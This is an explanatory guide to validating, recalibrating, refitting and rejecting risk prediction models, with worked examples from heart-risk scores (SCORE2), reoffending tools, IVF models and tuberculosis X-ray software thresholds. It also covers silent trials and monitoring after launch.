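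Recent methods estimate how much more data would improve decisions. Sadatsafavi and colleagues took a model of death after a heart attack, built on 17,796 patients outside the United States, and supposed it had been tested on only 500 US patients, 43 of whom died. At treatment thresholds of 5% and 10%, the model was so clearly better than treating everyone or no one that further data had no expected value. At 2%, testing it on another 1,000 patients had an expected gain equivalent to correctly identifying 806 more patients a year nationwide. The gain levelled off beyond about 4,000 additional patients.

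That gain depends on how many patients the decision affects. It was calculated for 800,000 heart attacks a year, so a country with 8,000 would gain about eight patients a year from the same study. This is another reason for small countries to share the cost. The method also applies only to the decision at a threshold. With 43 deaths, the O/E interval runs from about 0.75 to 1.33, which is too wide for telling patients their risk.

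Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and colleagues applied similar reasoning to the covid-19 model in *Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models* (2025). For 90% confidence that the intervals would be narrow enough, the study needed 1,181 people, mainly because of the slope. Without the slope, it needed 522. They recommend 522 because the extra 659 people would bring an expected gain in net benefit of only 8.8%. A study meant only to pick the best option at a 20% threshold with 90% confidence needed 306.

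These savings were possible because researchers had already tested the model in eight British regions, and the calculation treated London as another region like them. A ministry borrowing a model from another continent knows much less about how it will perform, so it should enter a wide range of possible O/E ratios and slopes. The calculation will then usually show more value in collecting local data. If the results still look too uncertain to support a decision, the ministry can treat the first few hundred cases as a pilot and keep adding to them.

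## Recalibrating, refitting or rejecting the model

A local validation often finds that a model ranks people fairly well but estimates their risks inaccurately. Van Calster, Van Hoorde and colleagues (2017), in *Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression*, argue that a disappointing result is not in itself a reason to discard a model, because it still contains useful information, such as which inputs matter. The deployer can correct the model with local data, and bigger corrections need more data.

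### The ladder of changes

The table shows the possible changes to a model with 14 inputs. *L* is the log-odds of the model's predicted probability *p*, ln(*p*/(1−*p*)), and the *x*s are the inputs.

| Change | New log-odds | Numbers to estimate | Local data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| New baseline | *a* + *L* | 1 | Predictions for local people and their total number of outcomes |
| New baseline and one multiplier | *a* + *bL* | 2 | Each person's prediction and outcome |
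| Refitting | *a* + *b*₁*x*₁ + … + *b*₁₄*x*₁₄ | 15 | Each person's inputs and outcome |
| New model | The same form, with other inputs | Depends on the inputs | The same, plus inputs that the old model lacks |

Changing *a* raises or lowers everyone's predicted risk. The calibration slope, *b*, pulls extreme predictions closer together when it is below 1. Models built from data on people followed over time, such as OxRec and SCORE2, use ln(−ln(1−*p*)) in place of *L*.

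The first two changes don't alter the AUC, because everyone keeps their place in the ranking. Both need only the model's output, so a hospital can make them even if the supplier keeps the formula secret, as long as the software shows a percentage and not just a category.

Refitting a model needs far more outcomes than resetting its baseline, because some inputs apply to few people. Suppose a probation service has followed 1,250 released prisoners, of whom 200 reoffended violently. That is enough to set a new baseline to within about 15%. But if 3% of the prisoners have a psychotic illness, the local weight for psychosis would depend on about 38 people, of whom about six reoffended violently.

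*External validation of models for predicting cumulative live birth* made the first three changes to a model that estimates a couple's chance of having a baby through IVF. These are four of its numbers:

| | Original | New baseline | Baseline and multiplier | Refitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −0.995 | −0.983 | −1.193 | −1.775 |
| Second cycle of treatment, compared with the first | −0.239 | −0.239 | −0.178 | −0.226 |
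| Injecting sperm into the egg, compared with ordinary IVF | 0.216 | 0.216 | 0.161 | −0.006 |
| Male infertility | −0.101 | −0.101 | −0.075 | 0.051 |

Recalibration hardly changed the baseline, so the model's predictions were about right on average. The multiplier on the weights was about 0.75, so the predictions were too extreme. Refitting showed that the weights were not all wrong by the same proportion. The weight for a second cycle stayed close to the original, while the weight for sperm injection fell to almost nothing. A single multiplier could not correct this, and with it the model still gave 17% higher predicted odds of a birth with sperm injection.

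### Choosing a step

Van Calster and colleagues describe a *closed test* for choosing between the options, based on the log-likelihood, which measures how well a model's predictions fit the outcomes. A refitted model always fits the data used to refit it at least as well as the simpler versions, so the analyst tests whether the improvement is larger than chance would produce. The analyst compares the refitted model with the original, then with the version that has a new baseline, then with the version that has a new baseline and multiplier, and chooses the first one that does not fit significantly worse.

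Suppose the log-likelihoods are −500 for the original, −492 with a new baseline, −484 with a baseline and multiplier, and −478 after refitting. The test statistic is twice the difference from the refitted model:

| Version compared with the refitted model | Extra numbers in the refitted model | Test statistic | Needed for significance at 5% | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 15 | 44 | 25.0 | Continue |
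| New baseline | 14 | 28 | 23.7 | Continue |
| Baseline and multiplier | 13 | 12 | 22.4 | Stop and use this version |

When local data are few, the closed test is poor at detecting a single kind of error because its first comparison checks for 15 kinds at once. If only the baseline is wrong, by an amount that a direct check of the O/E ratio would detect 80% of the time, the closed test will keep the original model more than half the time. A deployer should therefore also look at the O/E ratio and its interval, and should not treat a result of "no change needed" from 60 outcomes as evidence that the model is right.

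Studies disagree about how often refitting is worthwhile. Van Calster and colleagues applied their test to a model that predicts whether a pregnancy not visible on an ultrasound scan is failing, normal or ectopic (outside the womb). Recalibration improved the model a great deal, but the test still favoured refitting. The developers had used data on only 197 women, 12 of them with ectopic pregnancies, while the two new datasets had 128 and 126 ectopic pregnancies. The original weights were based on so little data that replacing them would discard little information.

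*Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* examined repeated updating and found that any updating was better than none. Refitting and the closed test never did better than simple recalibration, and they often needed much more data to match it. Most deployers should therefore start with a new baseline, or a new baseline and multiplier. Refitting makes sense when local outcomes are plentiful, or when there is a specific reason to distrust a weight, as there was for time in prison in Tajikistan.

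An analyst can also compromise between recalibrating and refitting by recalibrating the model and then letting each weight move away from its recalibrated value, with a penalty for moving far. This improved calibration in the pregnancy study.

### Moving from a base rate of 21% to one of 16%

Suppose a model comes from a population where 21% of people have the outcome, and a service wants to use it where 16% do. If the service knows only these two rates, it can multiply everyone's odds by

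$$\frac{0.16/0.84}{0.21/0.79} = 0.717$$

Someone with a stated risk of 30% has odds of 0.3/0.7, or 0.429. Multiplying these odds by 0.717 gives 0.307, which corresponds to a risk of 0.307/1.307, or 23.5%.

Services should adjust the odds, not the risk. Multiplying a 30% risk by 16/21 gives 22.9%, which is close enough. But when a model moves the other way, from a base rate of 16% to one of 21%, multiplying an 80% risk by 21/16 gives 105%.

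The shortcut is exact if the model was well calibrated where it was built and the inputs have the same distribution in both places among people with the outcome, and also among people without it. A person's odds of the outcome are the population's odds multiplied by how much more common that person's inputs are among people with the outcome than among those without. If only the population's odds differ between the two places, correcting them corrects every prediction. This may be roughly true of a diagnostic test, where the disease produces the same symptoms everywhere.

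The shortcut's assumption is often false for prognosis, where base rates may differ because the populations contain different mixes of people. In the earlier example of young and old people, predictions of 5% and 20% were correct in both countries, although the base rate was 12.5% in one and 19.25% in the other. The shortcut would raise the predictions in the second country to 8% and 29%, and the model would then predict 567 outcomes when 385 occurred.

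To avoid this error, the deployer has to estimate the baseline from local people's inputs as well as the local base rate. It runs the model on a representative group of local people and finds the value of *a* that makes the predictions add up to the number of outcomes observed:

$$\sum_i \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a+L_i)}} = \text{outcomes observed}$$

In the example, the predictions already add up to 385, so *a* is 0 and nothing changes.

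The figures of 21% and 16% are the Swedish and Dutch rates of violent reoffending from the OxRec studies. The Dutch formula, fitted to Dutch outcomes, turns a Swedish risk of 30% into about 21%, whereas the shortcut gives 23.5%. The shortcut is a reasonable first guess in this case, but it does not replace local data.

### Recalibrating from national statistics

Many countries have no cohort that they could use to correct a ten-year heart-risk model, but they do count deaths. SCORE2 and its Asian version, which Hageman, Huang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Risk prediction of cardiovascular disease in the Asia-Pacific region*, use those counts to set the risk level for each group of countries. The method has four steps, shown here with made-up figures for men aged 55 to 59:

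1. Take the yearly death rate from cardiovascular disease, which both projects got from the World Health Organization (WHO). Say it is 150 per 100,000.
2. Multiply it by the number of events, fatal or not, for each death. This comes from places whose records cover both. If there are four events per death, 600 men in 100,000 have an event each year. At that rate, the ten-year risk is 5.8%.
3. Enter the average blood pressure, cholesterol and smoking rate of men that age into the original model. Say it predicts 4%.
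4. Do the same for every age group, and fit a line relating the expected risks to the predicted ones. The line's intercept and slope are the two *rescaling factors* for men in that group of countries.

If *r* is the original model's risk and *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the rescaling factors, the new risk is

$$1-\exp\!\left(-\exp\!\left(s_1 + s_2\ln(-\ln(1-r))\right)\right)$$

For the 50-year-old smoker described at the start, the original model gives a risk of 5.0%. The factors for men in low-risk European countries are −0.5699 and 0.7476, which raise his risk to 5.9%. In very-high-risk countries they are 0.5836 and 0.8294, which raise it to 14.0%. This recalibration is the second step of the ladder, a new baseline and one multiplier, and it was done without following any local people.

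van Daalen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Risk estimation for the primary prevention of cardiovascular disease*, list the advantages. National statistics are cheap, cover the whole population and often come out every year, while a ten-year cohort describes risk as it was a decade or more ago. Cohorts also attract healthy volunteers. In *Development of an Australian cardiovascular disease mortality risk score*, correcting a model with national statistics tripled the predicted risk of death for an average man.

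The method assumes that the weights are the same everywhere. This is plausible for heart disease, because Hageman and colleagues re-estimated the weights in several Asian cohorts and found them very similar to the European ones. There is no comparable evidence for reoffending tools, and the Dutch multiplier of 0.76 suggests that weights can differ even within Europe. A probation service could still use national reconviction rates to set a baseline, if those rates match the tool's definition of reoffending.

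The number of events per death is harder to establish. *SCORE2 risk prediction algorithms* had no suitable data on it for Europe's very-high-risk countries and used the figure from the high-risk group. That figure was lower than in the lower-risk groups. If it is lower still in the very-high-risk countries, SCORE2 overstates risk there. SCORE2 may also understate risk, because some people in the data were probably already taking preventive drugs.

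### What the Asia-Pacific validation measured

Hageman and colleagues used records of 8.4 million people to estimate events per death. They then tested the recalibrated model in 13 studies from 12 countries, with 9,560,266 people, of whom 350,550 had a cardiovascular event. The C-index, a version of the AUC, was 0.71 when pooled and ranged from 0.61 to 0.84 across studies.

These figures measure ranking, which recalibration hardly changes, so they give almost no evidence on whether the new risk levels are right. The researchers checked calibration in only four datasets, because they thought the others did not represent their countries well enough. Predictions matched outcomes in Singapore and Thailand but were too high in South Korea and Brunei. Follow-up in Brunei lasted only seven years, which may explain some of the overprediction. The researchers had also used three of the four datasets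 to set the number of events per death, so these were not fully independent tests. Hageman and colleagues say that suitable data were often missing in high-risk and very-high-risk countries, where the model puts most men over the 10% mark.

Comparison with Europe gives another reason to check the low-risk version. Europe and Asia-Pacific both define a low-risk country as one with fewer than 100 cardiovascular deaths a year per 100,000 people. But a 50-year-old man who doesn't smoke has a predicted risk of 7% in a low-risk Asia-Pacific country, while a smoker with the same readings has a predicted risk of 5.9% in a low-risk European one. The Asia-Pacific countries may have more non-fatal events for the same number of deaths. The high predictions in South Korea suggest that the model may also be overstating these events.

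The European Society of Cardiology reports that researchers are making a version for Latin America and the Caribbean in the same way. They are using death rates and risk factors from 32 countries and plan to test the version in at least eight. A ministry in the region should ask how many of those tests will measure calibration.

### One baseline for a whole region

A regional baseline is an average, and some groups may be far from it. *Cardiovascular disease risk prediction in multi-ethnic Asian populations* tested the low-risk Asia-Pacific version in two samples of Singaporeans. It was satisfactory for Indian participants, but for Chinese participants in the lower three-fifths of predicted risk, it predicted more than twice the risk observed. For Malay participants, it overestimated risk at the low end and underestimated it at the high end, which a new baseline alone can't correct.

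The same researchers recalibrated the American Pooled Cohort Equations separately for each sex and ethnic group, using data from one of the two groups, and tested the recalibrated equations on the other. This is a fairer test than measuring calibration on the people whose data were used for the recalibration.

| | Events predicted | Events observed | O/E ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese men | 163 | 125 | 0.77 |
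| Chinese women | 75 | 50 | 0.67 |
| Malay men | 239 | 233 | 0.97 |
| Malay women | 112 | 151 | 1.35 |
| Indian men | 202 | 208 | 1.03 |
| Indian women | 115 | 110 | 0.96 |
| Everyone | 906 | 880 | 0.97 |

The local correction did better than the regional one, but it was still wrong by about a third for two of the six groups, which the total of 0.97 does not show. People in the second group were older and more often had diabetes, which may partly explain the error.

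Hageman and colleagues accept that differences remain within regions. They reply that the method works at any scale, so a country, or even a neighbourhood, with good figures on disease and risk factors can calculate its own recalibration factors. This is a fair answer for Singapore, but it helps less in countries with poor death records, which often have the highest risk. In *Validation of SCORE2 on a sample from the Russian population*, researchers instead used data from a national health study and adapted the model for the very-high-risk group.

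Brie, Mornoș and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SCORE2*, raise a different objection from Romania, a very-high-risk country. About 3.15 million Romanians live elsewhere in the European Union, and a Romanian who moves to Spain gets a much lower score on arrival, even though their body and habits are the same. Some of the difference between the two baselines may come from things that change with the move, such as medical care, and some from things that don't, such as earlier diet. The objection is therefore a good reason to validate the model separately for migrants, as the results from The Hague also suggest, but not to drop national baselines. Brie and colleagues propose adding a blood test and selective scans to SCORE2, but nobody has yet validated this scheme.

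### Finding the cause first

*Against reflexive recalibration* criticises analysts who adjust a model as soon as they find that its risks are wrong, without asking why. Its main example is a model of cancer recurrence that was built at Hospital A and gives the wrong risks at Hospital B because the two hospitals' pathologists grade tumours differently. Hospital B recalibrates the model. If Hospital B's grading is unusual, the new version will be worse than the original almost everywhere else. If Hospital B is about to adopt Hospital A's grading, the new version will soon be worse at Hospital B too. For instance, if recalibration lowered a 30% risk to 20%, patients whose real risk is 30% under the new grading would be told 20%.

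Recalibration can also spread an error from one clinic to another. Suppose two clinics each see 1,000 people with a true risk of 11%, and doctors treat anyone with a predicted risk of 10% or more. The first clinic measures blood pressure correctly, and its software predicts 11%. The second has a faulty device, and its software predicts 16.5%. The software therefore predicts 275 events across both clinics, but only 220 occur, an O/E ratio of 0.80. Adjusting the baseline for both clinics brings the ratio to 1 by lowering the predictions to about 9% and 13%. The first clinic, whose predictions were correct, then stops treating people whose true risk is above the treatment threshold. Replacing the faulty device would have avoided this harm and cost less than recalibrating.

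The cause should decide the response:

| Cause | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Local records count a different outcome | Heart failure included in one country and not another | Recount under the developer's definition |
| Staff measure or record an input differently | Family history noted only when the cancer was aggressive | Correct the form or device, or refit if that is impossible |
| The model is in use on another kind of patient | A heart-rhythm model built in the community and used on hospital stroke patients | Use it on the intended patients, or recalibrate for the new group |
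| Care differs and will go on differing | Intensive care units with different sedation practices | Recalibrate |
| The cause is temporary | An amnesty, or a laboratory changing its method | Wait, or recalibrate with an end date |

The paper also questions whether "local" is a useful unit, since patients in London probably differ more from those in north-east England than from those in Paris. About 5,000 American hospitals have an intensive care unit, many with fewer than five beds, so validating a sepsis model separately at each would be impractical. If researchers learn that a model fails wherever doctors use a certain sedation practice, every hospital can use that knowledge without a study of its own.

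This is a good argument for investigating the cause, but a weaker one for delaying recalibration. The paper is a commentary and doesn't measure whether looking for causes leads to better decisions. Causes are often uncertain, and several can operate at once, as in the Australian test of the heart and metabolic disease model. While analysts look for them, a model that overstates everyone's risk twofold continues to lead to needless treatment. The paper accepts recalibration once someone has considered the cause, and says that even a partial explanation helps. A deployer can reasonably check the definitions, devices and software first, which takes weeks, then recalibrate for the remaining error and record the suspected cause so that someone can review the correction when that cause changes.

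### When to refuse the model

The clearest reason to reject a model is that refitting it doesn't help. If the deployer has plenty of local outcomes, and the refitted model still has no higher net benefit than treating everyone, treating no one or keeping the present method, then the inputs contain too little information about local people, and changing the baseline or multipliers can't add more.

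A correction that doesn't last is another bad sign. A service might recalibrate on people released in one year, which sets the O/E ratio to 1 for that group, and then find a ratio of 1.4 among people released the next year. One such result could have an identifiable cause, such as a change in policing. If it happens again with no identifiable cause, the service can't know what level of risk next year's scores will correspond to.

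The deployer should also reject a model that predicts the wrong outcome. If a court wants to know the risk of violence and the tool predicts arrest for any offence, recalibration only produces an accurate estimate of the risk of arrest. The deployer should likewise reject a model that depends on an input staff can't obtain in time, if there are too few local data to refit the model without it.

If a model overestimates risk for one group and underestimates it for another, each group needs its own correction. If the groups are too small for that, or the law forbids treating them differently, the deployer may have to stop using the tool for some people or abandon it. Even the simplest correction is impossible if the supplier provides only risk categories or changes the software without notice.

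When there are very few outcomes, whether to accept the model depends mostly on the stakes of the decision. With 20 outcomes, an O/E ratio of 1 is compatible with a true ratio anywhere from 0.65 to 1.55. A clinic offering diet advice might accept that uncertainty, but a parole board deciding whether to keep someone in prison should not.

A deployer that rejects one model rarely has to build another. Binuya, Engelhardt and colleagues (2022) count about 60 models for the outlook after breast cancer and more than 300 for cardiovascular disease in *Methodological guidance for the evaluation and updating of clinical prediction models*, and many of these use much the same inputs. If the first model failed because of its outcome definition or its supplier, one of the others may be suitable. If it failed even after refitting, another model with the same inputs will probably fail too, and the deployer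 will need to find one with different inputs or go without.

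## Setting a local decision threshold for tuberculosis X-ray software

Tuberculosis X-ray software scores chest X-rays from 0 to 100 or from 0 to 1, with higher scores for images that look more like tuberculosis. Programmes ask everyone who scores above a threshold for a sputum sample, and with some products this threshold is the only thing they can adjust. A laboratory tests the sample for the bacterium, usually with a rapid genetic test called Xpert. WHO (2025) says that programmes may use the software in place of human readers for people aged 15 and over, a conditional recommendation that dates from 2021.

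A buyer can't refit this software, because it is a neural network whose weights the maker controls. A buyer also can't calculate an O/E ratio from the scores, because they are not probabilities. The Stop TB Partnership, an international alliance against the disease, warns in its guide that an image scoring 0.4 is not necessarily twice as likely to show tuberculosis as one scoring 0.2. The same score can also mean different things in different products.

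The buyer can still move the threshold, which for a yes-or-no decision has the same effect as correcting the overall level of the predictions. If a model predicts twice the true risk for everyone, a clinic will treat the same people whether it halves the predictions and treats at 10% or leaves them unchanged and treats at 20%.

The Stop TB Partnership's *Introduction to Threshold Selection*, a training module, gives an example with 15 people, three of whom have tuberculosis:

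| Threshold | People tested | Cases found | People tested who don't have tuberculosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 1 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 12 |
| 50 | 3 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 12 |
| 35 | 7 | 3 of 3 | 4 of 12 |

According to the module, only the maker can change the threshold inside the software. The contract should therefore state how quickly the maker will do so. If the screen shows the score itself, staff can apply a different threshold by hand in the meantime.

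### One threshold in seven countries

Worodria, Castro and colleagues (2026), in *A multi-country head-to-head accuracy comparison*, tested seven products on 3,901 adults who came to clinics with a cough that had lasted at least two weeks. The researchers tested everyone's sputum, whatever the X-ray showed, so they could count the cases that the software missed. When they set each product's threshold to find 90% of cases, specificity ranged from 30.9% to 73.5%. Three products (CAD4TB, qXR and INSIGHT CXR) reached 70%, the minimum in the targets that WHO set in 2014. (WHO issued new targets for screening tests in 2025.)

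An earlier analysis of almost the same group, with 3,927 people and five products, gives results by country. For CAD4TB, a threshold of 36.3 found 90% of cases overall, but between 80% and 95.5% in individual countries. Only South Africa met both minimums at that threshold. The researchers then reset the threshold in each country to find 90% of cases there:

| | Sensitivity at 36.3 | Specificity after resetting |
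|---|---|---|
| Tanzania | 80% | 47.6% |
| India, Philippines, Uganda | Between 80% and 90% | 64.4 to 68.3% |
| Madagascar, South Africa, Vietnam | Above 90% | 76.7 to 80.9% |

Suppose that 200 of every 1,000 people with a cough have tuberculosis. At 90% sensitivity and the overall specificity of 73.8%, a clinic does 390 tests to find 180 cases. At Tanzania's specificity of 47.6%, it does 599 tests to find the same 180. Compared with testing everyone, the software saves about 400 tests in Tanzania, down from 610 at the overall specificity.

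The likely reason is that three-quarters of the Tanzanian patients with tuberculosis had few bacteria in their sputum, and early or mild disease is harder to see on an X-ray. Chance may also have played a part, because the confidence interval for Tanzania's 80% overlapped with the overall figure. That overlap suggests that the sample included only a few dozen Tanzanians with tuberculosis, in which case the reset threshold would depend on a few of their scores. The researchers also chose each threshold and measured its specificity on the same people, so specificity would probably be slightly lower in a new group.

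Some products may suit a country better than others. In Tanzania, qXR had a specificity of 64% at 90% sensitivity, so a ministry there should compare products before setting a threshold for one.

For some groups, no threshold worked well with any product. At 90% sensitivity, CAD4TB's specificity was 46% among people with HIV and 58% among people who had had tuberculosis before. The highest figures for any of the five products were 53% and 58%. HIV makes the signs of tuberculosis fainter, while earlier disease leaves scars that can look like a new infection. Worodria and colleagues report that separate thresholds also did not solve the problem for people aged 50 and over. A clinic may reasonably decide to test everyone with HIV who has a cough, whatever their X-ray score.

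### What WHO's approval covers

In 2024 WHO invited makers to submit their software for independent evaluation. FIND, a Geneva foundation that assesses diagnostic tests, ran the products on its own validation platform, and WHO published the outcome as a policy statement, *Use of computer-aided detection software for tuberculosis screening* (2025). Six products met WHO's standards for people aged 15 and over, according to EATG's *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025). WHO does not yet recommend the software for younger people, and anyone it flags still needs a confirmatory test before treatment.

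Approval helps a ministry draw up a shortlist, but it doesn't make one threshold right for every country. WHO's reviewers found that accuracy varied substantially between settings, even for the same product at the same threshold. WHO's 2021 toolkit, *Determining the local calibration of computer-assisted detection (CAD) thresholds*, describes calibration as essential for each product in each setting and population. In this field, "calibration" means choosing the threshold, not checking whether stated risks are accurate.

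Published thresholds for the same software can differ widely. Version 7 of CAD4TB needed a threshold of 62 to find 90% of cases in Bangladesh, compared with 36.3 in the seven-country study. Both studies tested people with symptoms.

### Ways to set a threshold

The Stop TB Partnership's module describes four methods for setting a local threshold. It also describes a small check that the maker of CAD4TB does for programmes that buy the software through the Global Drug Facility, the partnership's supply service.

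| Method | Local data | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set and forget: use the maker's threshold or one from a study | None | Almost nothing | Assumes that the software works the same way everywhere |
| Maker's check | Up to 200 X-rays, half with tuberculosis and half normal | Included in the purchase, once only | Small, and out of date if the people screened change |
| Reactive adjustment: move the threshold a little when results look wrong | Scores and test results from routine work | Some staff time | No fixed rule for when to move it, or how far |
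| Iterative calibration: repeat the analysis until the programme meets a target | The same, with tests for everyone or only for high scorers | A skilled analyst | Can't count missed cases if only high scorers are tested |
| Full calibration study | An X-ray and a sputum test for everyone, whatever their score | About $9,000 to $90,000 for tests, plus staff | Slow and expensive where tuberculosis is rare |

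The manufacturer's validation may overstate the software's accuracy. If "normal" means an X-ray with nothing wrong on it, the validation leaves out people with scars or other lung diseases, whose X-rays cause many of the false alarms in practice.

WHO's toolkit explains how to run the full study. To measure a sensitivity of 90% to within five percentage points, the study needs

$$\frac{1.96^2 \times 0.9 \times 0.1}{0.05^2} \approx 138 \text{ people with tuberculosis}$$

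The study must screen more people where tuberculosis is less common. It needs 690 people at a prevalence of 20%, which is plausible in a clinic for people with symptoms, and 6,900 at 2%, which is plausible when screening a whole neighbourhood. At the toolkit's assumed $13 per test, the tests cost about $9,000 in the clinic and $90,000 in the neighbourhood. Two sites that each do ten tests a day, 20 days a month, would need under two months for the clinic study and 17 months for the neighbourhood study. WHO warns that this design may cost too much where prevalence is below 1%.

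A programme can save money by choosing 138 people with known tuberculosis and 138 without it from existing records. This works only if the people in the records are similar to those the programme will screen. Patients at a tuberculosis clinic usually have more advanced disease than people screened in the street, so a threshold based on clinic patients will probably be too high for street screening and miss early cases. *Computer-aided detection thresholds for digital chest radiography interpretation in tuberculosis diagnostic algorithms* (Vanobberghen, Keter and Jacobs, 2024) suggests that national tuberculosis surveys are a better source for street screening.

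To set a separate threshold for people with HIV, the study needs the full number of people with and without tuberculosis in that group. A country that plans to buy the software later can start collecting X-rays and test results now, and score the X-rays once it has chosen a product.

### The Manila programme

The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières used a cheaper method in Tondo, a crowded, poor district of Manila, where it offered X-ray screening from a truck to anyone aged 15 or over. *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* (Carnimeo, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team set the threshold for version 7 of CAD4TB.

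Before the software arrived, radiologists at the site had sent 224 of 641 people (35%) for a sputum test. The team ran the software on the same 641 X-rays and ranked the scores. The 224th highest was 27.03, so a threshold of 27 would have led to the same share being tested. The team chose 25 so that it would miss fewer cases at the start.

The laboratory could accept 30 samples a day from the software's referrals, and the truck screened up to 87 people a day, so the software could refer at most about 35% of them. In the first two weeks, 33 of 88 people (37.5%) scored above 25. With a threshold of 28, the software would have referred 29 of the 88, so the team raised the threshold from 25 to 28.

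After nearly eight months, the team looked at how many cases each range of scores had produced. The published counts give these figures:

| Score | Tests | Cases found | Tests per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 to 31 | 402 | 7 | 57 |
| 32 to 39 | 561 | 19 | 30 |
| 40 to 49 | 401 | 23 | 17 |
| 50 to 59 | 215 | 39 | 6 |
| 60 or more | 639 | 252 | 3 |

The team raised the threshold to 32, which avoided 402 tests but missed 7 of the 340 cases. At WHO's price of $13 a test, finding a case among people who scored 28 to 31 cost about $750, compared with about $33 among those who scored 60 or more. A programme with more money or a bigger laboratory could reasonably have kept testing people who scored 28 or more. The choice depends on how many tests are worth doing to find one case, and the weights in net benefit reflect the same kind of judgement.

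The maker's recommended threshold was 60. It would have saved 1,579 tests but missed 88 of the 340 cases, or 26%. (Elsewhere the paper gives 15.5%, which is the loss from raising the threshold from 50 to 60 alone.)

Between October 2022 and October 2023 the programme screened 14,739 people and found 633 cases, or 4.3%. The counts for the three thresholds add up to only 13,740 people, which would make the rate 4.6%.

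In interviews, staff said that seeing these figures, and knowing that the team could change the threshold, made them trust the software more. Some had lost confidence when it gave a low score to an X-ray that looked abnormal to them.

### The cases nobody looked for

Setting the software to refer 35% of people, as the radiologists did, matched their workload but not necessarily their accuracy, since the two could refer different people. The team could not fully compare their accuracy because only people who had symptoms, or whom the radiologists referred on the basis of their X-rays, would have had a sputum test.

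The same problem affects the programme's later figures. People who scored below the threshold had a test only if they reported symptoms such as a long cough or fever, or a doctor overruled the software. Many people with tuberculosis have no symptoms, including 26% of the cases in a 2016 national survey of the Philippines.

Carnimeo and colleagues report a sensitivity of 96% at a threshold of 28 and 97% at 32. Raising a threshold can't increase sensitivity among the same people, so the two figures must describe different groups. Both also leave out cases in people who weren't tested. While 28 was the threshold, 5,386 people scored below it. If 0.5% of them had undetected tuberculosis, the programme found 392 cases and missed 27, a sensitivity of about 94%. If 1% had it, the sensitivity was about 88%.

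The data can't establish which is closer, because the team had results for only 53 people who scored 24 to 27. One of them (1.9%) had tuberculosis, a rate no lower than the 1.5% among people who scored 28 to 31, so there is no sign that cases became rarer just below the threshold.

Comparing the periods before and after the change to 32 doesn't settle the question either. The share of people found to have tuberculosis fell from 4.9% to 4.2%, a drop of about 14%, while the team expected to lose only 2% of cases. The share referred also fell further than the old scores predicted, to 24.7% instead of about 27%. The people screened later were probably healthier, though chance could explain some of the drop.

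Testing a random one in ten of the 5,386 low scorers would have answered the question with about 540 tests, not many more than the 402 that the higher threshold saved. Analysts would then count each case in that sample ten times, as in the earlier weighted example for local validation. If a programme can't afford that, it can at least set a very low score threshold for testing during the first months. A screening project in Uganda asked for sputum from everyone who scored above 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

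The Manila method is a sensible way to avoid overwhelming a laboratory, and it was clearly better than the maker's threshold of 60. But a ministry should not quote the method's sensitivity figures as evidence of how many cases the software finds.

### Why a new version needs a new threshold

Makers often retrain their software, and the new version may give the same X-ray a different score. Codlin, Vo and colleagues ran two versions of INSIGHT CXR on X-rays from 2,708 people in Ho Chi Minh City, 280 of whom had tuberculosis (*Comparison of different Lunit INSIGHT CXR software versions when reading chest radiographs*, 2025). The median score rose from 0.35 to 0.61 with the new version.

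| | Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | People sent for testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 0.217 | 90.4% | 45.8% | 1,568 |
| New version, old threshold | 0.217 | 96.4% | 23.1% | 2,138 |
| New version, new threshold | 0.480 | 90.4% | 43.2% | 1,633 |

A programme that installed the update and kept its threshold would have done 570 more tests to find 17 more cases, and its laboratory would have noticed the extra tests. With CAD4TB, keeping the threshold after an update could instead reduce both the number of tests and the number of cases found. The Stop TB Partnership's module reports early results in which a threshold of 50 found 97% of cases with version 6 but 90% with version 7. The programme would have done fewer tests, so the update would have looked like a success even though the programme missed about three times as many cases.

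The new version of INSIGHT CXR was slightly better at ranking people (AUC 0.78, up from 0.76). But when Codlin and colleagues reset the threshold to find 90% of cases, its specificity did not differ significantly from the old version's. The improvement was mainly among older men who had had tuberculosis before, and at thresholds higher than most screening programmes would use. A programme can therefore ask the maker what an update improves before accepting it, though Codlin and colleagues complain that makers give little guidance on this.

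Resetting the threshold for a new version of the software takes much less work than setting it the first time, if the programme has kept its X-rays. It can run the new version on a few hundred recent images, including those of people who had no sputum test, and find the threshold at which the same share of people is referred as before, to avoid overloading the laboratory. To check that the new version finds as many cases, the programme also needs stored X-rays with test results, ideally including some from low scorers. A radiologist had already judged almost all the Vietnamese X-rays abnormal, so they are suitable for comparing two versions, but Codlin and colleagues warn against using them to choose a threshold for screening. The programme should keep the old version running until it has chosen the new threshold.

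## Silent trials and monitoring after launch

Analysts usually clean the records before a local validation. Once a model is live, its software takes inputs straight from a hospital's or prison's systems, sometimes with a field empty or a file in an unexpected format. A silent trial tests the model under these conditions. The software scores each new case as it arrives but hides the score from the staff handling the case. Analysts later compare the scores with the actual outcomes.

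### What to run, for how long, and when to stop

The deployer should run the exact version it plans to launch, on the equipment and data connections that staff will use, and score every case that staff would score. A review of AI for choosing heart-rhythm drugs, *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*, recommends locking the model first, then checking missing data, calibration, subgroups, delays, and how often patients fall outside what the model can handle.

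As with the local validation, the deployer should decide beforehand which results would stop the launch. The limits will vary, but these are reasonable ones:

| What to check | Compare it with | Reason to stop |
|---|---|---|
| People with no score | Everyone who should have had one | The gap is large, or falls mostly on one group |
| Scores | The same cases calculated separately | Any difference larger than rounding |
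| Share of people flagged | The share in the local validation | A large difference that nobody can explain, or more people than staff can see |
| Time to produce a score | The moment when staff decide | The score arrives too late |
| Accuracy | Recorded outcomes | Results outside the limits set for the local validation |

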